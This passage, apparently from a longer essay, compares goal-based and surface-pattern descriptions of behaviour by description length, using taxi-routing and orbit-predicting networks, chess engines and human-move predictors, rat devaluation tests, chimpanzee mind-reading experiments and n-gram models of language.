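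In the network trained on shortest paths, the same method recognized only 12.7% of intersections to that standard and 23.5% of next intersections, and none of the network's rides passed the detour test. But both networks have a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination and favors moves toward it, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. This helps explain how a network with a poor map can handle new destinations. The rule "take a legal street roughly toward the destination" requires a goal but almost no planner, so it lies between the two kinds of description. It works on ordinary streets but fails when the way to the destination first leads away from it. In the network trained on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues also found a single direction of activity that they could turn up or down to make the taxi head for its destination or wander.

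### Planets

A planet's path also has a surface description and a deeper one, though a planet has no goal. Kepler described orbits as ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

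They then gave the network some examples of gravitational forces and trained it further to predict them. If it had learned Newton's law, this should have been easy. Instead, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of these laws, the force did not depend on distance. The predictions of a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities implied the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. Similarly, when networks trained on the board game Othello reconstructed a board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

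Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the network's design. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training. When a network was given the last 100 positions, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the forces less well. When it was given only the last two, which are too few to fit an ellipse but enough to apply Newton's law, it encoded the forces almost perfectly instead.

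The ellipse-fitting network predicted the orbits more accurately than the force-based network, because averaging over many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Someone comparing the two by their prediction error on familiar orbits would therefore have chosen the surface description. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better on motions unlike those in its training data, but they did not test this.

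## Human chess moves

Unlike planets, chess players have a goal, to checkmate the opponent's king, which takes only one line to state. This goal, the rules, and a routine for looking ahead are enough to choose a move in any position, including positions nobody has ever reached, so chess should suit the goal-based description. We can check how well the goal predicts people's moves because the website Lichess alone has records of more than a billion games.

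### Chess in four kilobytes

The Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament for chess programs, holds a side event in which no program may exceed 4,096 bytes (32,768 bits), about the size of 700 words of plain text. According to Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k*, the entrants play above grandmaster level. Ice4 won the fourth event with 43.5 points out of 48 and no losses, and Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* gives its rating as 3041. On the Elo scale, which most chess ratings follow, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points.

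The 4,096-byte limit doesn't count everything these programs need. According to the project page *4ku*, by kz04px, one entrant stores its source code in compressed form and compiles it at launch, so the compiler isn't counted. The program's size therefore depends on the programming language, as description lengths generally do. Masaitis reports in *4ku 3.0*, a forum post about a newer version, that the second version is rated 2692 on CCRL, a rating list for chess engines.

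A network can also play well without looking ahead, as AlphaGo's policy network does in Go. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained such networks for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The largest has 270 million parameters, which take up 4.3 billion bits at 16 bits each. That is about 130,000 times the size of a four-kilobyte chess engine.

| Program | Size in bits | Looks ahead | Rating |
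|---|---|---|---|
| 4ku, second version | 33,000 | Yes | 2692 among engines |
| Ice4 | 33,000 | Yes | 3041 among engines |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 4.3 billion | No | 2299 against programs, 2895 against people |

The ratings come from different pools of opponents, so we can't use them to tell which program is stronger. The network's two ratings, both from Lichess, differ by almost 600 points. But all three programs play far better than most people, and the network takes vastly more bits to describe than the other two.

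The network's parameters store the results of searches that another program made earlier. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish, the strongest engine of the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years to produce. The network learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. A four-kilobyte engine doesn't store such results, so it has to search at every move. Even so, by a rough count, the network needs over a trillion arithmetic operations to compare 30 legal moves, and Ruoss and colleagues call its speed impractical.

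Memorized positions can't explain its strength, because only 14.7% of the test positions also occurred in training, and most of those were from openings. Still, it doesn't fully replace a planner. When it is winning easily, several moves get the top score, and it may switch between ways of winning without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such cases. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also reported grandmaster-level play without search, from BT4, a network of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero.

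Some of the 4,096 bytes are used to find good moves in the time available, because searching every game to its end would never finish. People also have limited time, so one might hope that a limited engine would play like them.

### Engines as predictors of people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared a program's preferred moves with the moves people made in the same positions in Lichess games. They sorted the games by the players' ratings into nine groups, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each. They left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock and the first ten half-moves of each game, since players often know openings by heart. This left about 500,000 positions per group.

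Two of the programs, Stockfish and Leela, were built to win. Stockfish searches using evaluation rules that experts wrote, and Leela combines search with a network that learned by playing against itself. The third, Maia, is a set of nine networks with a design similar to Leela's. Each network learned to predict the next move by training on 12 million human games at one rating level, and it predicts without search. The table shows how often each program matched the moves of the group of players it predicted best.

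| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version shown | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version shown | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% |

"Wants to win and searches well" thus fails to predict more than half of people's moves. People who play badly don't seem to play like a good engine that searches less deeply, although chess websites weaken their engines in this way. Every version of Stockfish, including those that searched least, matched strong players more often than weak ones. To predict even a fairly weak player, an observer should choose the strongest version rather than assume a shallower search.

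Some of the misses occur without any mistake by the player, because several moves are equally good and the goal doesn't determine which one a person will choose, as with the triangle's equally short ways to a balloon. Such ties don't explain all of Maia's advantage over Leela. If they did, the advantage should disappear in positions with only one good move, but it stayed about the same whether the second-best move was nearly as good as the best or much worse.

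Maia also predicted bad moves better than Leela, including *blunders*, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define as moves that lower the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. So players at the same level tend to make the same mistakes. In a separate test where half of the moves were blunders, a network used the position, the players' ratings and the clock to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, and was right 71.7% of the time. An engine could also predict some blunders, because they are more likely in positions with only one good move, but it can't predict which bad move a person will choose.

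Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves rose by about three percentage points when it received the last six moves by each player as well as the current position. A perfect planner could ignore those earlier moves, because the best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position. With a human player, they may reveal a plan she is following or a part of the board that has her attention.

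A goal-based description can include patterns of error, but each one takes bits to state. Suppose players at one level often overlook a bishop's long retreat. If describing this pattern takes 100 bits and saves two bits per game, including it shortens the total description after 50 games. With millions of games, thousands of such patterns are worth including, and the list of errors soon becomes much longer than the goal and the planner, so most of the "goal-based" description consists of habits.

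### Search that stays close to habits

Adding search to Maia made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse in the original study. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got better predictions by controlling how far the search could depart from Maia's habits. They used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores one possible continuation of the game at a time. At every position s along the way, it tries the move a with the highest value of

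Q(s, a) + c × τ(s, a) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q(s, a) is the average result that the search has found for the move so far, and τ(s, a) is Maia's probability that a person would make it. N(s) counts the moves already tried from the position, and N(s, a) counts how often this one was among them. With a large c, the search keeps to moves that people like, and with a small c it follows whatever seems to win. After many continuations, the result approximates the policy π that maximizes

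expected result − λ × D(τ‖π),

where D(τ‖π) is the extra log loss from using π instead of τ to predict moves drawn from τ, and λ grows with c. The policy thus aims to win but pays for each departure from habit.

The table gives the share of human moves matched after 50 continuations per position, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

| Players' rating | Maia alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
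|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |

At its best setting, search adds 0.2 percentage points for the weakest group and 1.1 for the strongest. Too much freedom to search makes predictions worse at every level, which may explain the earlier result. The gain also tends to grow with thinking time. For players rated 1900, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in fifteen-minute games with 15 seconds added per move, although the second figure has a standard error of 0.56. Both trends make sense if stronger players and players with more time look further ahead.

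Search had a much larger effect on playing strength. With c = 2, Maia with search scored 88% against Maia alone. So a description can capture almost all of a player's predictable habits and still miss much of what makes her win. The Go experiments gave similar results. The engine KataGo matched only 35–43% of professionals' moves, while a network that imitated professionals matched 57.8% without search and 58.5% with it. Even experts' moves are therefore hard to predict from the goal of winning alone.

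### Counting the bits

These results allow a rough comparison of total lengths. A position has about 30 legal moves, so guessing takes 4.9 bits per move. The goal-based description takes 3.84 bits per move, assuming that a four-kilobyte engine matches the moves of players rated 1900 as often as Stockfish does, 41.1% of the time, and that all other moves are equally likely. Jacob and colleagues report a log loss of 1.440 for Maia alone and 1.418 with search, or 2.08 and 2.05 bits if these figures are in nats, as is usual.

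Describing Maia takes far more bits. If its filters cover three by three squares, as is common in such networks, its 12 main layers have about 440,000 weights, or 7.1 million bits at 16 bits each. For the search, I add the size of a whole four-kilobyte engine, which is probably more than the search needs. The table gives total lengths in millions of bits, counting 50 moves per game.

| Description | 100 games | 10,000 games | 1 million games |
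|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.02 | 2.45 | 245 |
| Engine with random errors | 0.05 | 1.95 | 192 |
| Maia | 7.09 | 8.12 | 111 |
| Maia with search | 7.12 | 8.13 | 109 |

The engine gives a shorter description than guessing after about 600 games. Its description remains the shortest of the four until about 79,000 games, when Maia with search gives a shorter one. Maia alone never gives the shortest. Habits account for nearly all of the improvement over the engine, but search saves enough bits to offset its own length once the data cover about 21,000 games. Compared with guessing, the engine saves 1.1 bits per move and Maia saves 2.8, both less than the 3.3 implied by Dennett's remark about chess opponents.

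Treating all other moves as equally likely puts the engine at a disadvantage. A better rule, like the one for taxi routes, would make a move less probable the more it lowers the chance of winning. This would distinguish small mistakes from absurd ones and add little to the description's length. The engine would hold its lead for longer, but it would still assign the same probability to two equally bad moves even if people often make one and never the other. The move-matching test can't measure how much the better rule would save, because it uses only the engine's first choice.

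With enough games, the shortest description of perfect play becomes a poor description of human play. This is partly because chess has only one goal. In the maze, each new goal made the planner more compact relative to the table of junctions, whereas another million games of chess only repeat the same human habits.

### Better imitation and stronger players

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, improved the description of habits itself. Their system, Allie, treats a game as text, with moves as words. It uses a 355-million-parameter language model that they trained further on 91 million games. Given all earlier moves and both players' ratings, Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and the outcome of the game.

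On 884,049 positions, Allie without search, which only imitates human play, matched 55.7% of human moves. Maia matched 51.6%, or 4.1 percentage points fewer, even though the researchers used the version closest to each player's rating. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, matched 53.7%. Adding search, and with it the goal of winning, raised Allie's result by only 0.2 percentage points, to 55.9%, with the benefit appearing at ratings of 2300 and above.

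Zhang and colleagues also had Allie play people on Lichess. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie without search performed like a player rated 2136. Ordinary search raised this to 2318. A third version, which searched a number of continuations proportional to the time it predicted a person would think, reached 2528. The two versions with search matched human moves equally often, 55.9% of the time, yet differed by 210 points in strength. A few critical moves decide a game between experts, and these barely affect an average over all moves. For an observer who cares about who wins, the goal is therefore more informative than the match rates suggest.

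Later work has mostly kept refining the description of habits. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, a model trained on Lichess games played up to July 2025 that predicts a move from the position and both players' ratings. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human moves and builds a system that adds search to it.

Individual players have their own habits. *Matilda* reports that training Maia further on one person's games raised its match rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, but this took at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the original Maia was often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduces the data needed by first matching a new player to a fixed set of prototype players and then adjusting the match to the player's own moves. *Matilda* says that one method of this kind, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games. Once an observer has a good general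 model of players, a description such as "plays like prototype 17" takes only a few bits, so a person's habits can be as short to state as a goal.

A much simpler surface description predicts the next move from only the last few moves. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) builds such models for seven skill levels and reports accuracy up to 39.1% better than its benchmark. This is a relative improvement, so it can't be compared with the match rates above. Accuracy fell around the fiftieth half-move, perhaps because most games had left the familiar sequences by then, but Allie and Maia predicted moves better as the game went on.

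A player's habits from ordinary games are less useful for predicting her moves when her aim changes. Suppose she needs only a draw in the last round to win a tournament. A goal-based description can give a draw the same value as a win, and the search will then favor safe moves. A network trained on ordinary games would keep predicting her usual attacking moves, at least until her moves in this game pointed to a different style. The chess studies measured move prediction only in ordinary games, but Jacob and colleagues tested Maia on players stronger than those it was trained on. Search improved its predictions more for these players than for players at the level of its training games.

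## Rats, chimpanzees and the choice between mental states and behavior rules

Experimenters can change a rat's goal by spoiling the food it works for. A rat that presses a lever to get food should press less once it dislikes the food, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have used this *devaluation test* since the early 1980s to tell goals from habits. They have also long argued about whether chimpanzees predict what rivals will do from what the rivals see and know, or only from rules about how rivals behave.

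### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food regardless of what they did. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then made each rat dislike one of the foods by making the rat ill after it ate that food. This was the lever food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. In the final test, the rats could press the lever but got no food.

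Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain a difference between them. Withholding the food also matters, because a rat that received it could learn from pressing that the lever now had a bad result. Without the food, the rat can only combine its new dislike with what it learned about the lever in training. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

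During training, the habit "in this box, press the lever" and the goal "it wants the food and knows that the lever brings it" predict the same presses. If the goal takes 20 more bits to state, the odds are about a million to 1 in favor of the habit, and ten thousand more presses don't change them. Only the test can. Suppose that for a rat that dislikes the food, the probability of a press in any ten-second interval is 80% under the habit and 20% under the goal. Each interval without a press moves the odds 2 bits toward the goal, and each interval with one moves them 2 bits back. If the rat presses in one interval out of five, the odds become even after about 17 intervals, or less than three minutes.

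Adams found in 1982 that the result depends on how much the rat has practiced. Some of his rats earned food with 100 presses before he made them dislike it, and others with 500. In the test, the dislike made the first group press less, but the second group pressed as much as if nothing had happened to the food. Later researchers found that long practice has the same effect on human adults. An observer of the second group would have seen five times as many presses that fitted the goal of getting food, but would have been wrong to predict from that goal that the rats would press less.

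Other factors besides practice affect whether a habit forms, and some experiments with long training have not produced one. In one study, participants performed two actions to earn video clips, and the experimenters then showed them one of the clips until they tired of it. Participants who had trained with both actions available chose the action that earned the other clip. Those who had trained with one action at a time chose both equally often, although the two groups had performed each action the same number of times. One explanation is that someone who acts at a high and steady rate never finds out what happens when she doesn't act, and so loses track of what the action is for. To tell which kind of training produced the presses, an observer would need a record of the available choices as well as the presses.

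### What a rival knows

In the chimpanzee dispute, the animal is itself an observer, since it also has to predict what others will do. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello let pairs of chimpanzees compete for food. A dominant chimpanzee does not let a subordinate take its food, so the subordinate has to judge whether the dominant will go for a particular piece. Subordinates tended to avoid food that the dominant could see or had watched someone hide, and to go for food that the dominant had not seen. The experimenters concluded that chimpanzees understand what others can see.

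This ability is called *mind-reading*. Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, points out that nobody can observe another's mind directly, so mind-reading must be a special kind of behavior-reading. To explain what makes it special, he treats the mind as an *intervening variable*, a state that stands between what happens to someone and what they do. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, accepts this view of the mind but doubts that it helps us learn whether animals have a concept of other minds.

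Whiten argues, as the psychologist Neal Miller did earlier, that such a variable reduces the number of links needed between causes and effects. Suppose a chimpanzee has three signs to go by: the rival was facing the food when someone hid it, has a clear view of it now, or inspected the hiding place earlier. Each sign makes it more likely that the rival will go to the food, guard it, and chase off anyone who approaches. Separate rules from each sign to each action make nine links. If every sign leads to "he knows where the food is", and this leads to every action, six are enough. In general, n causes and m effects need n × m direct links, but only n + m through one state.

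| Causes | Effects | Direct links | Links through one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

Introducing the state saves (n − 1)(m − 1) − 1 links, so a state with only one cause or only one effect makes the description longer. Counting links also leaves out the bits needed to define the state. If each link takes 5 bits, the three-by-three case saves 15 bits, and a definition of "knows" could easily take that many.

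The links must also match the observed behavior. Rules that pass through one state must strengthen or weaken together, unlike nine separate rules, whose strengths can be unrelated. If a rival who inspected the hiding place earlier goes to the food but does not guard it, the description through one state needs an exception. Three such exceptions cancel the saving in links.

When the links do fit, the larger benefit comes in situations new to the chimpanzee. If it discovers a fourth sign, such as the rival having smelled the food, it needs only one new link to predict all three actions. A chimpanzee with separate rules needs three new ones, and can't expect the rival to guard the food after smelling it until it has seen the rival do so.

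The same counting argument applies to the rats. A slightly longer habit, "press the lever unless its food has made you ill", could explain a single devaluation test. But a food can also lose its value because the rat has eaten its fill or because the food has turned bitter, and the rat might also earn it by pulling a chain or running down an alley. If each of the three ways of devaluing the food weakened each of the three ways of earning it, an explanation by habits would need nine rules. An explanation using one variable for how much the rat wants the food would need six links, one for each way of devaluing the food and one for each way of earning it.

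### Sober's test for an inner state

Reducing the number of links is a reason to hope that an inner state exists, but the philosopher Elliott Sober looked for data that could reveal one. In *Black box inference* (1998), he suggests a way to test a model with an intervening variable against a model without one. He applies it to a conditioning experiment and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to think about mental states.

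How often a stimulus produces one response can't show whether an inner state lies between them, because a direct link and an indirect link through a state can give the same frequency. Two responses to the same situation can be more informative. If each response has its own rule, then once we know the situation, knowing one response doesn't help us predict the other. Statisticians say that the situation *screens off* the responses from each other. If both responses depend on an inner state that is sometimes present and sometimes absent, they will tend to occur together even when the situation is the same.

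*Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) describes how Sober would apply this to chimpanzees that steal food from a human competitor. In earlier experiments, the chimpanzees overwhelmingly preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and to open a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. Sober suggests giving the same chimpanzee both tasks close together. If it thinks "he might notice me", choosing the opaque tunnel should make it more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor. If it follows two unrelated rules, one about walls and one about noise, the choices should not be correlated.

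The correlation may be hard to detect. Suppose the thought occurs to a chimpanzee half the time, and the chimpanzee chooses well on each task 90% of the time when it has the thought and picks at random when it doesn't. It then chooses well on both tasks in 53% of pairs, compared with 49% if the choices were independent. Taking the shared thought into account would save only 0.025 bits per pair, so it would take about 400 pairs to shift the odds in its favor by a factor of 1,000. If the thought always occurred, there would be no correlation, even though the inner state was real. Animals that nearly always succeed, as these did, leave little variation to measure. Hunger or alertness could also affect both choices, so the experimenters would need a further task that hunger and alertness affect but that is unrelated to being noticed.

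Andrews raises a different difficulty, which is that a chimpanzee might connect walls and noise through the idea of detection, without any thought about minds. Something can detect without having a mind, as litmus paper detects acid. If the chimpanzee has learned that it loses food whenever a rival detects it, it will prefer both the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor, and the two choices will be correlated. Sober's test can therefore provide evidence of a shared inner state without showing that the state represents someone's mind.

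### Rules about behavior

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, had already argued that rules about behavior could be general. A chimpanzee can group cases of pursed lips and bristling hair under the concept of a threat display and expect a charge to follow. In the food contest, it could use the rule that a dominant chimpanzee who was facing the food when someone hid it will probably go after it.

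The same rule can also explain the result of a control condition. One dominant chimpanzee watched someone hide the food, and then a different dominant came in to compete for it. Subordinates were more willing to approach the food than when the same dominant returned. They may have understood that the newcomer did not know where the food was, or they may have expected less competition from a chimpanzee that had not been present and facing the food.

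Povinelli and Vonk use the economy argument against mind-reading. To infer that a rival has seen the food, a chimpanzee must first notice where the rival was and which way he was facing. Crediting chimpanzees with mind-reading therefore means assuming they have both a concept of the behavior and a concept of the mental state, when the first might be enough. Povinelli and Vonk accept that some hypothetical set of data could justify the second concept, but deny that the existing observations do.

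Their reply means we should compare two intervening variables, because "was present and facing the food" can also link several signs to several actions. If it links them as well as "knows where the food is" does, each takes six links, and a mind-reader who needs both concepts has the longer description. Whiten's mental-state concept does give a shorter description than a list of separate rules, but a single concept of behavior can shorten it just as much. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, similarly thinks that many animals may have a purely physical notion of line of sight, based on distance and whether anything is in the way.

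Whether a predictor uses a concept of a mental state or a behavior rule matters only when the two lead to different predictions. Andrews concludes that the argument rests on an artificial division between knowledge of behavior and knowledge of minds. In her view, some knowledge of regularities in behavior is knowledge of mental states, and a concept that sorts behavior in the right way is a concept of a mental state. This would remove the disagreement between the two sides, although Povinelli and Vonk could answer that a chimpanzee with a concept of facing need not have any idea what seeing is like.

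*Model selection* compares models by weighing how well they fit against how complex they are, much as description length does. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) argues that Sober's use of model selection does not answer Povinelli and Vonk, but that they can be answered by applying it to the models in the chimpanzee's own head, because this reveals an advantage that mind-reading could give the animal. This resembles the argument about goals and compression, with the chimpanzee as the predictor. But the usefulness of such a model to chimpanzees is not evidence that they have one. Clatterbuck, in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, accordingly says that model selection helps explain the advantages of intervening variables but does not provide a way to test for them.

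### Buckets, goggles and barriers

Povinelli and Vonk looked for a situation in which chimpanzees could not rely on a rule learned from watching how others behave. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees could beg from a person with a bucket over her head or one with a bucket on her shoulder, and they showed no preference for the person who could see. Even a preference would have been weak evidence that they reason about mental states, because chimpanzees have many chances to learn how others act when something covers their eyes.

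Adapting a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, they proposed letting a chimpanzee put two buckets over its own head. It finds that everything goes dark under the red bucket but that it can still see under the blue one. It then meets two people, one wearing each bucket. The colors are arbitrary and the chimpanzee has never watched anyone else wear the buckets, so its rules about other people's behavior give it no reason to prefer either person. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it has probably used its own experience to infer what that person can see.

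The behavior-rules hypothesis predicts the chimpanzee's choice no better than a coin flip. Suppose the chimpanzee begs from the person wearing the blue bucket eight times out of ten, as often as the mouse headed for its cheese. A mind-reading hypothesis that predicts this rate would save 0.28 bits per choice, and 36 choices would favor it by odds of about 1,000 to 1. The choices would have to come from many chimpanzees or many new pairs of objects, because a chimpanzee that has begged a few times can learn which person responds.

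According to Andrews, chimpanzees passed a version of this test in 2015 and ravens in 2016. Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, combined it with a test of whether apes expect others to act on false beliefs. The apes first had experience with an unfamiliar barrier, then watched a video in which an actor saw an object go under one of two identical boxes and went behind the barrier. While he was there, the object moved elsewhere and then disappeared. Only apes that had found the barrier opaque looked at the box where he had last seen the object, as if expecting him to search there.

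The crucial difference between the apes was what they had learned about the barrier, so an explanation of their gaze based only on events in the video would be incomplete. This weakens a standard objection to eye-tracking tests, that general mechanisms of attention and memory might direct an ape's gaze without any thought about the actor. A simple rule such as "people search where they last saw something" would still require the ape to work out what the actor saw.

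Andrews had objected even to the original proposal. A chimpanzee that puts on opaque goggles may notice that it can't do things, and infer that anyone else who wears them can't either. It would then steal from the wearer without thinking about sight. Derek Penn and Povinelli replied that the chimpanzee would need the idea of a condition that keeps the wearer from knowing what is going on and so from responding, which is more general than a memory of bumping into objects. Andrews thinks one could describe this condition in terms of information instead of experience. The disagreement is now quite narrow, because in both descriptions the chimpanzee projects an inner condition from itself to someone else and predicts new behavior from it.

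In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina argues that the experiments support mind-reading but not the alternatives that skeptics offer. Description length gives a reason to take this argument seriously. If a skeptic makes up a new rule after each experiment, each rule adds bits to the skeptic's total. A general behavior-rules hypothesis avoids this, but if it is compatible with any result, it has to spread its probability over all of them, so it needs more bits to encode the actual result than a hypothesis that predicted it. A skeptic could avoid both problems by specifying the rules before the next experiment.

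### Bennett's condition

Biologists also need a way to recognize behavior that can be explained without mental states. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, complains that neither Dennett nor the ethologist Donald Griffin provides an adequate one. Griffin saw signs of intentional action in caddis fly larvae, which build cases from pieces of leaf in a staggered pattern. If someone trims the front of a case to a smooth edge, the larva cuts pieces of a different shape and restores the pattern. Heyes warns that people see intentions in such behavior too readily, since they also attribute them to triangles and circles moving in a film.

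Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposes a *unity condition*. We may explain a class of behavior by a goal only if the goal covers all of it and no single mechanistic generalization does. A thermostat fails because one rule about its switch covers everything it does. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue would also fail if a simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement. An animal that hunts rabbits by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, and finds them by many kinds of sight, sound and smell, very probably passes. We could not predict from any single rule about muscles and smells that it will go after a rabbit somehow. For the caddis fly, the answer depends on whether one mechanism, such as fitting each leaf to the edge in front of it, produces both the original case and the repair.

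Bennett's distinction depends on how we group situations. "A sweet smell" is a *sensory* kind, and "evidence that digging would lead to food" is an *evidential* kind. If all the situations in which an animal acts share a smell it can detect, the rule about the smell takes precedence, even if human observers notice only the evidence. Situations that differ only in a few variables, such as the fly's distance and direction, still count as one kind. The condition is also a matter of degree, and a goal that unites thousands of mechanisms is better justified than one that unites three.

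The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still want to catch them. Bennett answers that if it makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, there is little intuitive reason to attribute a goal to it. If it recognizes flies by many different clues, it satisfies the condition even with a single kind of movement. The condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone has found it. Donald Davidson misread Bennett as saying that an animal would lose its goals when scientists discovered a mechanism.

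The unity condition resembles comparing the lengths in bits of the goal and the best surface description, and choosing the surface description if they tie. But Bennett would also reject the goal if a single mechanical rule covered the same behavior, even if the rule were much longer than the goal. A simplicity-weighted prior would favor the goal over such a long rule, at least until the two made different predictions.

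Bennett does not think that unity is enough for prediction. In his example, Joe hates exactly those cities he knows whose governments have a ward system, about forty in all, each for a separate reason unrelated to wards. The generalization is true but gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. Suppose he knows 80 cities. Listing the forty he hates takes about 77 bits, while choosing "has a ward system" from a million ways of classifying cities takes only 20. A predictor with a simplicity-weighted prior would therefore expect Joe to hate the next city with a ward system, and would be misled. But a coincidence of this size is extremely unlikely, so a predictor that assumes such patterns are not coincidences will seldom be wrong.

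Bennett says an animal's goal can predict new behavior only if there is a reason why its many mechanisms all serve that goal. Evolution can supply one, by preserving mechanisms because they helped the animal's ancestors get food. Learning can supply another, because an animal that drops methods that fail and keeps those that work will probably find further ways to the same end. Bennett imagines animals with a rich set of inherited methods and no ability to learn. Their goals would predict their behavior well in familiar surroundings, but after a few relevant changes the animals would die. The rats that Adams had rewarded for 500 presses could learn, but they behaved much like these animals in a test where no food arrived to correct them.

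## Predicting text and a path-finding task from surface patterns

People write to persuade, explain or amuse, so a predictor could describe a text by the writer's goal, what she knows and how she puts her plan into words. It could also rely on surface patterns in which words usually follow which. These patterns work especially well for text, because there is a huge amount of it to count and most words depend heavily on the few before them.

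Language models learn from text mainly by *next-token prediction*. A network receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the network to lower its average log loss.

### Counting word sequences

An *n-gram* is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model looks up the last n − 1 tokens in a large collection of text and counts what came next. If "the tired dog" occurs 200 times and "slept" follows it 50 times, the model gives "slept" a probability of 1/4. Longer contexts are more informative, but many of them never appear in the collection.

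*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) therefore matches as much of the preceding text as it can find anywhere in the collection, with no limit on the length of the match. The collection had 360 billion tokens and excluded documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. A conventional model with n = 5 correctly predicted 29% of the tokens in human writing, and the model without a limit predicted 47%. When it could match at least 15 preceding tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at completing long words, common phrases and names once they had begun, but not at predicting the first token of a name.

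An accuracy of 47% does not determine the length of the description. The unlimited model gives zero probability to any token that has never followed the matched context, so its log loss becomes infinite the first time such a token appears. Liu and colleagues therefore measured log loss only after mixing the counts with a neural network's predictions. Adding counts from 1.8 trillion tokens reduced the log loss of Llama-2 70B, a large network from 2023, from 2.22 to 1.98 bits per token, so the network had evidently left many surface patterns unused. On Wikipedia articles written after the counted text was collected, a simple mixture with a smaller version of Llama-2 reduced log loss by at most 0.08 bits per token, and not at all in one of the five months tested.

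In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often such rules reproduce a network's top guess. He trained a network with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories. His rules use up to seven preceding tokens and can ignore some of them or treat them as wildcards, so "the tired dog" and "the brown dog" count as the same context. This gives 378 distinct rules. For each prediction, he chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's. The table compares these choices with a single fixed rule, which uses the longest matching context up to the limit.

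| Preceding tokens allowed | Best rule for each prediction | One fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

With another measure of closeness, the best rules matched 79% of the network's top guesses. On Wikipedia, they matched 68%, and the fixed rule matched 43.9%. Much of the agreement comes from choosing the rule after seeing the network's answer. Specifying one of 378 rules takes up to 8.6 bits, whereas encoding the actual next token with the network takes only about 1.6 bits, so the 79% figure doesn't mean that a short list of rules can replace the network. Nguyen calls the result a description, not an explanation, because it doesn't predict which rule will fit.

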